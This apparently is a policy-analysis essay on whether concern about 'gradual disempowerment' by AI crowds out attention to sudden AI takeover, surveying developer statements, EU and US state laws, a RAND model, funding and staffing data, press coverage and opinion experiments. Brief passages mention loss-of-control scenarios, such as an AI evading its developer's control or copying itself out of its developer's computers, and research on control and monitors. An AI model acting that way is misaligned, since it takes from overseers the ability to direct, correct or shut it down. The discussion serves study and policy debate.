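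Annual reports to American regulators show a similar gap, for the simpler reason that they exist to warn investors about threats to the company and its shares. A developer can fill one in honestly without mentioning what its products might do to everybody else. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 listed companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to more than 43% in those for 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. Competitive risk here means that a rival might use AI better, which gives a company a reason to hurry, whereas Saeri and colleagues were looking for companies that admitted the dangers of hurrying.

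The table compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said and done about each risk by early October 2026.

| Risk | Public statement | Research | Threshold that can limit training or release | Pause or limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | Altman in July 2025; OpenAI's policy paper | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, at all three companies for weapons; OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have one for cyberattacks | OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber capabilities |
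| Takeover or loss of control | Altman in July 2025; Amodei; Lehane, who writes of misalignment | Alignment research at all three | Indirect, through thresholds for AI that improves itself or does AI research | OpenAI's pauses in August and September and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic's paused training environments |
| Individual over-reliance on AI | Altman in July 2025 | Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic; OpenAI's study of over-reliance | None; Google DeepMind's covers deliberate manipulation only | None |
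| Loss of human influence over the economy and the state | Altman in July 2025; Ball, for himself | Anthropic's data on how people use AI at work; OpenAI's grants for policy ideas | None | None |
| Concentration of power and wealth | OpenAI's policy paper; briefly, Lehane | OpenAI's grants for policy ideas | None | None |

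## What governments have acted on

Officials who used gradual disempowerment as cover would cite the slow loss of human influence when arguing that they did not need binding rules. Governments have passed some binding rules on advanced AI and refused others, so the worry can be checked against their laws and the reasons they gave for refusing. Their laws mostly deal with weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape control.

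### What triggers a duty

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this and gives signatories a recognised way to comply with these binding duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

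The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Hammer Co.'s robots would meet neither definition, even though the workers lose their jobs and the influence that came with them. The firm can redirect the robots or switch them off at any time, and the robots aren't trying to change what anyone believes.

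The code does leave some room for gradual disempowerment. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples they should draw on include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from "concentration of power". According to CSET, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk must reduce it and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable. In principle, a European regulator could ask why a developer released a model that threatened democratic processes, but developers write their own criteria for what is acceptable. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and gradual disempowerment may not qualify because older models can also replace workers such as bookkeepers.

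California's SB 53 leaves no such room. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives its definition of a catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must do one of three things:

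- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude gradual disempowerment almost by definition, because it would happen through many separate decisions, such as replacing a worker. Losing influence is also neither an injury nor damage to property.

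Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing these catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But each developer chooses its own thresholds, so SB 53 makes companies' promises enforceable but doesn't require them to be strict. A promise to limit people's dependence on AI might not be enforceable at all, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk.

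New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is weaker than the version legislators passed in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through crimes an AI system committed without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's approach. Even the earlier version did not address the loss of human influence over institutions.

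The closest thing to a law on that subject is a different part of the EU's AI Act, which covers particular uses of AI. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and those that help judges apply the law. People must be able to oversee such a system and override its output. This requirement resembles the rule Tarn could have set for itself, and it would protect some of the human discretion that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. It limits how an agency may use a system, but not how many officials the agency replaces. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties, and for uses like these they now apply from December 2027.

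Governments have therefore acted more on loss of control than on gradual disempowerment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, count SB 53, the EU code and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal among the recent texts that address loss of control and place obligations on developers. These obligations are mostly to test, document and report. A developer that says its next model might escape control will have more of this work to do than one that worries about the slow erosion of human influence, but it won't necessarily have to stop developing the model.

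### Human autonomy in official reports

Governments have received at least an outline of the slow scenario. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 summarised the first *International AI Safety Report*, which experts wrote for the 30 countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The report distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop properly overseeing them. Passive loss can happen because decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, because people trust automated decisions too much, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

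The 2026 edition lists loss of control among the ways AI can malfunction. It puts "risks to human autonomy" in a separate group of systemic risks, alongside the effects of AI on jobs. It discusses autonomy mainly in terms of individuals, whose critical thinking may weaken as they rely on AI tools, or who may grow lonelier through using AI companions. The report covers two of the ingredients of gradual disempowerment, lost work and weakened judgement, but largely leaves out Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions serve people because they need them.

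The report summarises evidence and does not recommend particular policies. A minister could cite it to support a law, or cite its uncertainty to support waiting.

### RAND's model of lost agency

In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, which advises governments, published *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They tried to develop a measure of how close a society is to the point of no return, which Kulveit and colleagues lacked. They used social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

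Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a question if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive once any member left. In a five-person planning committee that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision and no two can, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three people each. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

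They describe three ways in which AI can change these figures. The committee shows how each would work:

- **Human disenfranchisement** removes people from the decision. If the council cuts the committee to three people because software now does most of the work, two members are enough to settle a decision.
- **AI enfranchisement** gives AI systems a share in the decision. If AI systems take two of the original five seats, only one of the ten minimal coalitions consists entirely of people. If they take three seats, they can outvote the people without any human support.
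- **AI agenda control** leaves all five people in their seats but lets an AI system choose which options reach them. If it reduces 40 sites for a new school to three, the members still vote freely, but on a choice that the system has mostly made.

In an interview carried by Homeland Security Newswire, Boudreaux calls the last of these the most subtle, because people would not know about the options the system had left out. Counting the committee's votes would not reveal the omission either, so an auditor would have to treat the preparation of the shortlist as part of the decision.

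In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. The definition allows that coalition to be either a handful of people or a set of AI systems, so the same measure would also detect an extreme concentration of human power. This suits the slow scenario, in which either outcome leaves most people without influence.

Moon and Boudreaux use the term "gradual disempowerment", and their proposals go further than a call for more research. They want researchers to test whether AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, and governments to track that number over time. They want organisations to check whether they could return to human decision-making, which requires keeping enough people who know how to do it. Above all, they ask policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical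 infrastructure.

A legislature that adopted such a minimum would have a hard numerical constraint, but nobody has yet said what the number should be. The constraint would bind the ministry or army that uses the AI system, not the developer. It is also much easier to count the members of a small committee than the people who make decisions across an economy. Nobody votes on whether bookkeepers should keep their jobs, so it is hard to say who belongs to the coalition that decides it.

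### The reasons governments give

In a debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the British government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, began with AI's "transformative potential" for science, public services and growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to Hersey, her main argument was that the country could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (*UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

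That argument has some force when the threat is an attack by a foreign state, since a country that builds strong AI can also build defences. Applied to gradual disempowerment, it supports the opposite conclusion, because wide and rapid deployment is how people lose their influence. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be a poor choice of cover for a minister making that argument.

According to Westminster Brief, ministers have also said that existing regulators can deal with AI, informed by the findings of the government's AI Security Institute. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. No bill had appeared by the time of the Lords Library briefing, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had told a Commons committee that she was thinking more about specific areas than "a big all-encompassing bill".

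In the United States the usual reasons for not slowing AI down are competition and growth. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a House hearing entitled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", which the senior Democrat opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Members of Congress evidently did not need a gentler risk to talk about, but the hearing's title already reflected the case against slowing down. In September 2025 Senator Ted Budd chaired another hearing, which warned against "needless overregulation", according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. A year later, as The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* pointed out, three years of talk in Congress had still produced no federal AI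 law. Krueger told a Canadian committee that the main American argument against stopping the race was that China would build superintelligence anyway.

Axios reported that in mid-September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for AI guardrails and wrote that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the United States was not going to put on the brakes. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

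The accord comes closer to providing cover than anything governments have said about gradual disempowerment. It lets six companies and a president present themselves as acting on AI risk, and none of them faces a legal penalty for ignoring it. But the accord is about superintelligence, so the signatories did not have to change the subject to a slower, milder risk, as the charge assumes. The auditors may still find something useful, and a company that publicly breaks its word may face other consequences.

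A decision in California more closely resembles what the critics fear. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly on the grounds that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. In effect, he used concern about ordinary uses of AI to argue against a hard constraint aimed at catastrophe. But he also argued that the bill could hold back innovation, he never mentioned a loss of human influence, and Kulveit and colleagues had not yet published their paper. Newsom then commissioned a report from experts and in 2025 signed SB 53, described in an analysis for the California Assembly as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

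The main reasons officials gave were national competition, economic growth, confidence in existing regulators and, in Trump's case, confidence in himself. None of these officials told legislators to worry about a slow loss of human influence instead of an AI takeover.

### Who uses the idea, and for what

The term "gradual disempowerment" is almost absent from the official record. It does not appear in the definitions of risk in the EU code or SB 53, or in the House of Lords Library's briefing on loss of control. Krueger, who helped write the paper that introduced the term, did not use it in his opening statement to the Canadian committee. It does appear in research written for policymakers, such as Moon and Boudreaux's. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, for the slow end of a range of ways people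 might lose control of AI. At the fast end, an AI system rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers. Legislators who have barely heard of the idea can hardly use it as an excuse, so its absence from the record is weak evidence about what they would do with it later.

The idea comes up a little more often than the term "gradual disempowerment", and the people who raise it usually want more rules. At the same Canadian hearing in February 2026, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said that companies were building general AI to replace workers and that no country had a viable plan for the consequences. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026), he asked Canada to adopt the conditional ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, which his institute launched, to support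 AI tools that help people do their work, and to clarify the law on liability. Users would answer for systems they meaningfully control, developers would share the blame where that control is inadequate, and nobody could pass responsibility to the machine. This would make it expensive for a developer to sell a system that leaves its users only nominally in charge. Aguirre thought the greatest danger was AI that improves itself beyond human control, rather than job losses.

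Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, made a similar argument in the House of Lords on 8 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said that, long before any dramatic accident, Britain risked relying so heavily on a few foreign-owned technologies that it could no longer act as a sovereign state. Her example was a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had just given the American company Palantir for support with critical operational decisions. She wanted audits carried out in Britain, government purchasing that builds up domestic suppliers, "the ultimate power to say no", and more autonomy and power for the AI Security Institute. She was more concerned about Britain losing influence to American firms than about people losing it to AI. She also raised the danger of runaway systems in the debate, which Lord Fairfax of Cameron had opened by calling for a ban on superintelligence.

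Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, saying the UK needed an AI bill because of the harms AI does to rights. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, complains that the government has made no commitments in response.

One speaker in Kidron's debate, the Green peer Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, did turn from superintelligence to a milder subject. She said she was sceptical of the hype around human-level AI and wanted to talk about "a different risk". She described a flood-prediction trial in Northumberland that depends on electricity, data and computer networks, any of which could fail, and warned against treating a computer's judgement as better than local knowledge. This is roughly the pattern Ngo predicts, but Bennett did not use this risk to argue against regulation, and she was not an AI developer.

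## Money, staff, papers and press coverage

If work on gradual disempowerment has displaced work on technical alignment, the loss should show up in grants, staff numbers or published papers. Comparing the two budgets over time is one test, but it can overstate or understate the displacement.

In an invented example, funders spend $100 million on alignment and $5 million on gradual disempowerment. Two years later they spend $150 million and $20 million. Alignment's budget has grown by half, but its share of the total has fallen from 95% to 88%, which a critic could describe as a retreat. Whether alignment lost anything depends on where the extra $15 million would otherwise have gone. If all of it would have gone to alignment, alignment would have had $165 million, so it lost about 9%. If only a third would have, it lost about 3%. If the money came from a foundation that funds only economics,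 alignment lost nothing.

Neither a falling share nor a growing budget therefore settles whether displacement occurred. But the money that moved from alignment to gradual disempowerment can't exceed what gradual disempowerment received. Alignment could have lost more than that only if the idea persuaded some funders that alignment wasn't worth funding and they gave the money to neither. In that case, alignment funding should have shrunk or at least stalled.

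### Funding for AI safety since 2024

The largest funder in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover more than alignment research, because fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people, and grantees will spend some of the money over several years. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

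Some of the largest grants clearly went to alignment or related technical work. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, the new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to safely get useful work from AI systems that may be misaligned. Together, the two grants exceed everything Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

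The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 guide for people seeking grants, compares Coefficient Giving with other funders. Many of its figures are estimates based on public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | In line with its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in its published total from January to June, doubled |
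| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess, based on $130 million granted so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The middle of an announced range of $20 million to $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $16 million | $50 million | Various |

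Together these funders gave about $540 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because funders also give through one another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because the bulletin counts publicly listed AI safety grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, while Coefficient Giving counts only the three kinds of work described above.

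The table omits government programmes, such as the Alignment Project run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and whatever developers spend on their own research and grants. Including them would probably raise the alignment total further. But not all the money in the table pays for alignment. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

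### What went to gradual disempowerment

None of these funders reports gradual disempowerment as its own category, so there are no yearly figures to compare with their totals. The clearest figure is a grant to ACS Research, the group that Kulveit co-founded and that led work on the 2025 paper. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $706,000 for the group in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), about 2% of a total of $34.33 million. ACS Research could claim $306,000 of this only if other donors also gave. The grant was for general support, and ACS Research also studies how groups of AI systems behave, so only part of the money paid for work on gradual disempowerment.

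A broader count includes other organisations. 80,000 Hours lists four possible places to research gradual disempowerment: ACS Research, Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $103,000 for Forethought and $194,000 for two teams at Rethink Priorities. Even if all three organisations had spent every dollar on gradual disempowerment, which they surely did not, the total would be about $1 million, or 3% of the round.

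The fund's panels of evaluators judged applications in three tracks. According to its records, $689,000 of the $706,000 ACS grant came from the "Freedom" track. One of that track's three evaluators was Mowshowitz, who strongly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' diagnosis. The six evaluators on the main track contributed $17,000. Support for the grant was therefore narrow, but its backers still took the risk of AI takeover seriously. The Freedom track recommended $1.56 million, more than twice what it gave ACS Research, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international ban on building superintelligence.

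Grants for work on gradual disempowerment are more likely to have displaced alignment grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) than at Coefficient Giving, because SFF's budget is not growing and a grant to ACS Research leaves less for other applicants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29.4 million of the 2025 round went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. Its author classified 89 organisations by looking at their websites, and had the impression that the fund used to spread its money more widely, including on reducing the risk of nuclear war. AI work as a whole seems to have gained at the expense of work on other catastrophic risks, but the analysis does not divide the AI money by threat model.

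In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". The last title is closer to Ngo's preferred label, "empowering humans", than to "gradual disempowerment", and the round could cover quite different projects. The grants will show which projects the fund had in mind.

Similar technical groups receive much more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a technical safety non-profit, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, over 40 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for ACS Research. That compares FAR.AI's commitments from all its funders with a single grant, and ACS Research may have had other income. Coefficient Giving offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas in a single call for technical proposals in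 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

### How large the loss could be

In the invented example, alignment loses 9% of the funding it would otherwise have had. For that to have happened in 2026, when Coefficient Giving alone committed about $1 billion, gradual disempowerment would have had to take about $100 million from alignment, roughly 140 times the recommended grant to ACS Research. Spending on the topic could have multiplied since 2025, but none of the large grants that Coefficient Giving describes is for gradual disempowerment.

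The grant that comes closest to funding work on gradual disempowerment is a three-year, $68 million award to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is adding programmes on the economics of AI. Kulveit and colleagues ask for this kind of measurement, but Epoch will also use the money to expand its tests of AI models, which are as useful to people who fear an AI takeover. If the whole grant counted as spending on gradual disempowerment, and all of it would otherwise have gone to alignment, the loss would be about $23 million a year, or 2%.

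These limits depend on the large grants Coefficient Giving chose to describe. Its totals may include smaller grants for gradual disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours lists Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, as a place to work on the problem. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to assess. Besides AI safety, it funds a separate cause it calls economic impact, and its AI team covers young people as well as misaligned models. A donor with a stake in a frontier developer could prefer these softer subjects to alignment. But the foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, so a 2026 grant for economic research would take money from alignment only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it there.

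Staff time may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on what it can do, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It still rejects many proposals, including good ones. A funder in this position could neglect alignment if its grant-makers spent their hours on gradual disempowerment, even if the grants were tiny. Its recent choices suggest that this isn't happening. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that draws leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

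### Staff

Staff are harder to count than funding. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time staff in many lines of research. Coefficient Giving paid for the review, and its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. They estimated that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour during and after training, though much of that is ordinary product work at AI companies. They estimated over 100 people on filters and monitors that block harmful outputs, 10 to 100 on reading models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and 5 to 50 on control, the kind of research Redwood does.

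Arb Research leaves out policy and what it calls indirect risk, so it doesn't cover gradual disempowerment. The five closest topics it covers concern many AI systems, or the social rules and values that AI systems should follow. Its estimates for these topics add up to between 35 and 55 people. It lists ACS Research, Kulveit and Ngo under the same topic, theory for aligning multiple AI systems, which is one of the smaller alignment topics, with about ten people. Ngo expects others to misuse Kulveit's term.

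The staff estimates are too rough to show a small shift towards gradual disempowerment. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the researcher Alex Altair corrected the entry for his own project from "1-10" staff to 2. If ten alignment researchers had switched to gradual disempowerment, the ranges would probably look the same. Counts of people working outside technical research are no better. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) relies on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety, and acknowledges that some may be too high. A reader also objected that the count included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A rise in such figures could come from a change in what is counted.

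Kulveit and Douglas, first and second authors on the 2025 paper, still work on technical questions. Arb Research lists Kulveit's essays on the psychology of language models and on what counts as an individual AI system, and one by Douglas on the pressures that shape models' personalities. In May 2025 Douglas published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of what he would do if he had "way more time". The topic's main proponents are too busy to pursue it, and it has not drawn in many people.

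Some of the people gradual disempowerment attracts come from outside alignment research. 80,000 Hours thinks more people should work on the problem and suggests backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology, political science and machine learning. It labels its profile of the problem "exploratory" and is unsure what would help. Jason Collins found the subject through a course on AI strategy and then compiled a reading list because, he writes, it is the AI risk on which his background offers the most insight. He had previously written in favour of handing more decisions to algorithms, since statistical prediction often beats human judgement. Nothing suggests that he would otherwise have worked on alignment, though he is only one case.

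The clearest competition for places is at MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. One research stream, described in MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, studies in which jobs teams of people and AI could keep up with AI working alone, and whether a long period of such teamwork would leave people with more power at the end. Someone who takes a place there cannot spend the same months on alignment, but MATS files the stream under policy, governance and forecasting, so it probably competes mostly with other policy work. Drago co-wrote an essay series on how automation could disempower people economically. He also co-founded a start-up that built AI models to serve their individual users, and later joined the technical staff of Thinking Machines, an AI company. In his case, at least, concern about gradual disempowerment led to technical work on AI.

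Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of employees at each of five large AI developers. It lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and only one, Societal Impacts, has a name that suggests work on gradual disempowerment. The others include interpretability, control, alignment testing and model welfare. A developer that wanted more alignment researchers would find far more people outside its safety teams than in its work on social effects.

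### Papers

Longterm Wiki recorded 49 citations of Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper in April 2026, about fifteen months after it went online. Some of the citing papers will have mentioned gradual disempowerment in passing or criticised it, so the count is only a rough guide to the amount of research on the topic. The website of Arb Research's review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 69 papers from 2025 in just five categories of model testing, 34 of them in general tests of capability. The two counts cover different periods and Arb Research selects what it lists, but the gap would be much larger if the comparison included all alignment research.

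The core of the literature is also rather insular. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) has ten core readings, seven published since the start of 2025. Five of the seven are the original paper, two summaries of it, an interview with Duvenaud and the Anthropic study that Douglas and Duvenaud helped write. A sixth, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes much of the argument. Most of Collins's other readings are studies of automation, which go back to 1983 and cover problems such as operators losing the skill to take over when a machine fails. Psychologists and engineers did much of this research decades before anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, so citing it takes no resources from alignment research.

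Collins also lists four organisations "working on (or at least noting)" the risk. Only ACS Research and the AI Objectives Institute, which includes one of the paper's authors, have a stream of work on it. The other two mention a similar danger under the name "enfeeblement". A personal reading list like this will have gaps, including any unpublished work at the companies. But if dozens of researchers had left alignment for gradual disempowerment, a reader looking for their papers in May 2026 should have found more.

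### Other causes of a shift

Alignment's share of AI safety money could still fall in the next few years for reasons unrelated to gradual disempowerment. New funders have their own interests, and the OpenAI Foundation alone could change the mix because much of its remit lies outside alignment. Biosecurity is also a much larger competitor for funding than gradual disempowerment. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, while its AI safety grants grew about sixfold. Since both grew, the increase in one doesn't show that it took money from the other.

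Security incidents probably push money towards technical work. Coefficient Giving's description of its grant to Redwood mentions that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. But Coefficient Giving doesn't say that the incident caused its record spending in August, and its budget had already doubled the year before. It attributes the rise to signs that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and to the prospect of many new donors, for whom it wants organisations to be ready. If the incidents did speed up grants for control research, gradual disempowerment would have lost a little funding, but the loss would be hard to detect because alignment funding would have risen anyway.

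Companies and non-profits also compete for the same researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to attract them, and a new programme, Project Tailwind, looks for people who could found safety organisations, especially staff at frontier developers. Moves between these employers could easily change the number of alignment researchers in one place without changing the total. If three alignment researchers left a non-profit for Anthropic, a critic who looked only at non-profits might blame the drop in alignment staff on a newly popular topic.

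### Press coverage

Press attention can shift even when funding does not, and journalists can change the subject more easily than grant-makers can. In February 2025 The Decoder's *Study warns* introduced gradual disempowerment as a lesser-known existential risk, contrasted it with sudden takeover, and covered proposed remedies, including regulation and taxes. Twenty months later, a CBS News headline still told readers they had never heard of the scenario. This is only one headline, and writers like to offer something new, but it would be an odd choice if the idea had already replaced takeover in the news.

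In the CBS article, Chooi did put the slow scenario at the top of his list, and considered it as worrying as engineered pandemics and more destructive cyberattacks. Another researcher, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, argued for "strategic friction", which means designing AI products so that people have to take part at set points in the work. She said that both the companies that build AI and the organisations that use it could do this. Her proposal would burden developers somewhat, because it would make products slower and perhaps less attractive to buyers, but it would not stop anyone from releasing a model.

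Three articles, counting the opinion column in The Indian Express, are too few to show how much coverage gradual disempowerment gets or whether it has grown. A proper test would count articles about each risk each month and check whether coverage of takeover fell as coverage of the slow scenario rose. The incidents and pauses of 2026 would complicate the comparison, because they probably raised coverage of takeover regardless of coverage of the slow scenario. CBS News opened its article on the slow scenario with the steady arrival of new AI assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which happens in almost any week.

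## Experiments and surveys on whether one AI risk crowds out another

Experiments can show whether reading about one AI risk makes people care less about another, while counts of newspaper articles only show what journalists wrote about. Researchers show different articles to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have done this on a large scale, but they tested a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does.

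### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology and let nobody take part twice.

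Hoes and Gilardi had three groups each read five headlines with the opening text of the articles. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third they asked all three questions.

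The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
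| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
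| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result suggesting that they distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The third experiment did not reproduce this. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

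Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This gives some support to the claim that a milder risk is easier to endorse, at least among the public. But the immediate harms were things like bias, misinformation and job losses. Job losses are an early step in gradual disempowerment, but they are much less severe than people losing control of the economy and the state.

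### Opinions and budgets

Critics of gradual disempowerment fear that a slow risk distracts people from a sudden one. Hoes and Gilardi's public data could provide a rough test of this, because one group in their experiment read only about immediate harms. If that group rated existential risks lower than the control group did, reading about milder harms would have reduced concern about more extreme ones. A null result would be reassuring but not decisive, since nobody in the experiment read about gradual disempowerment.

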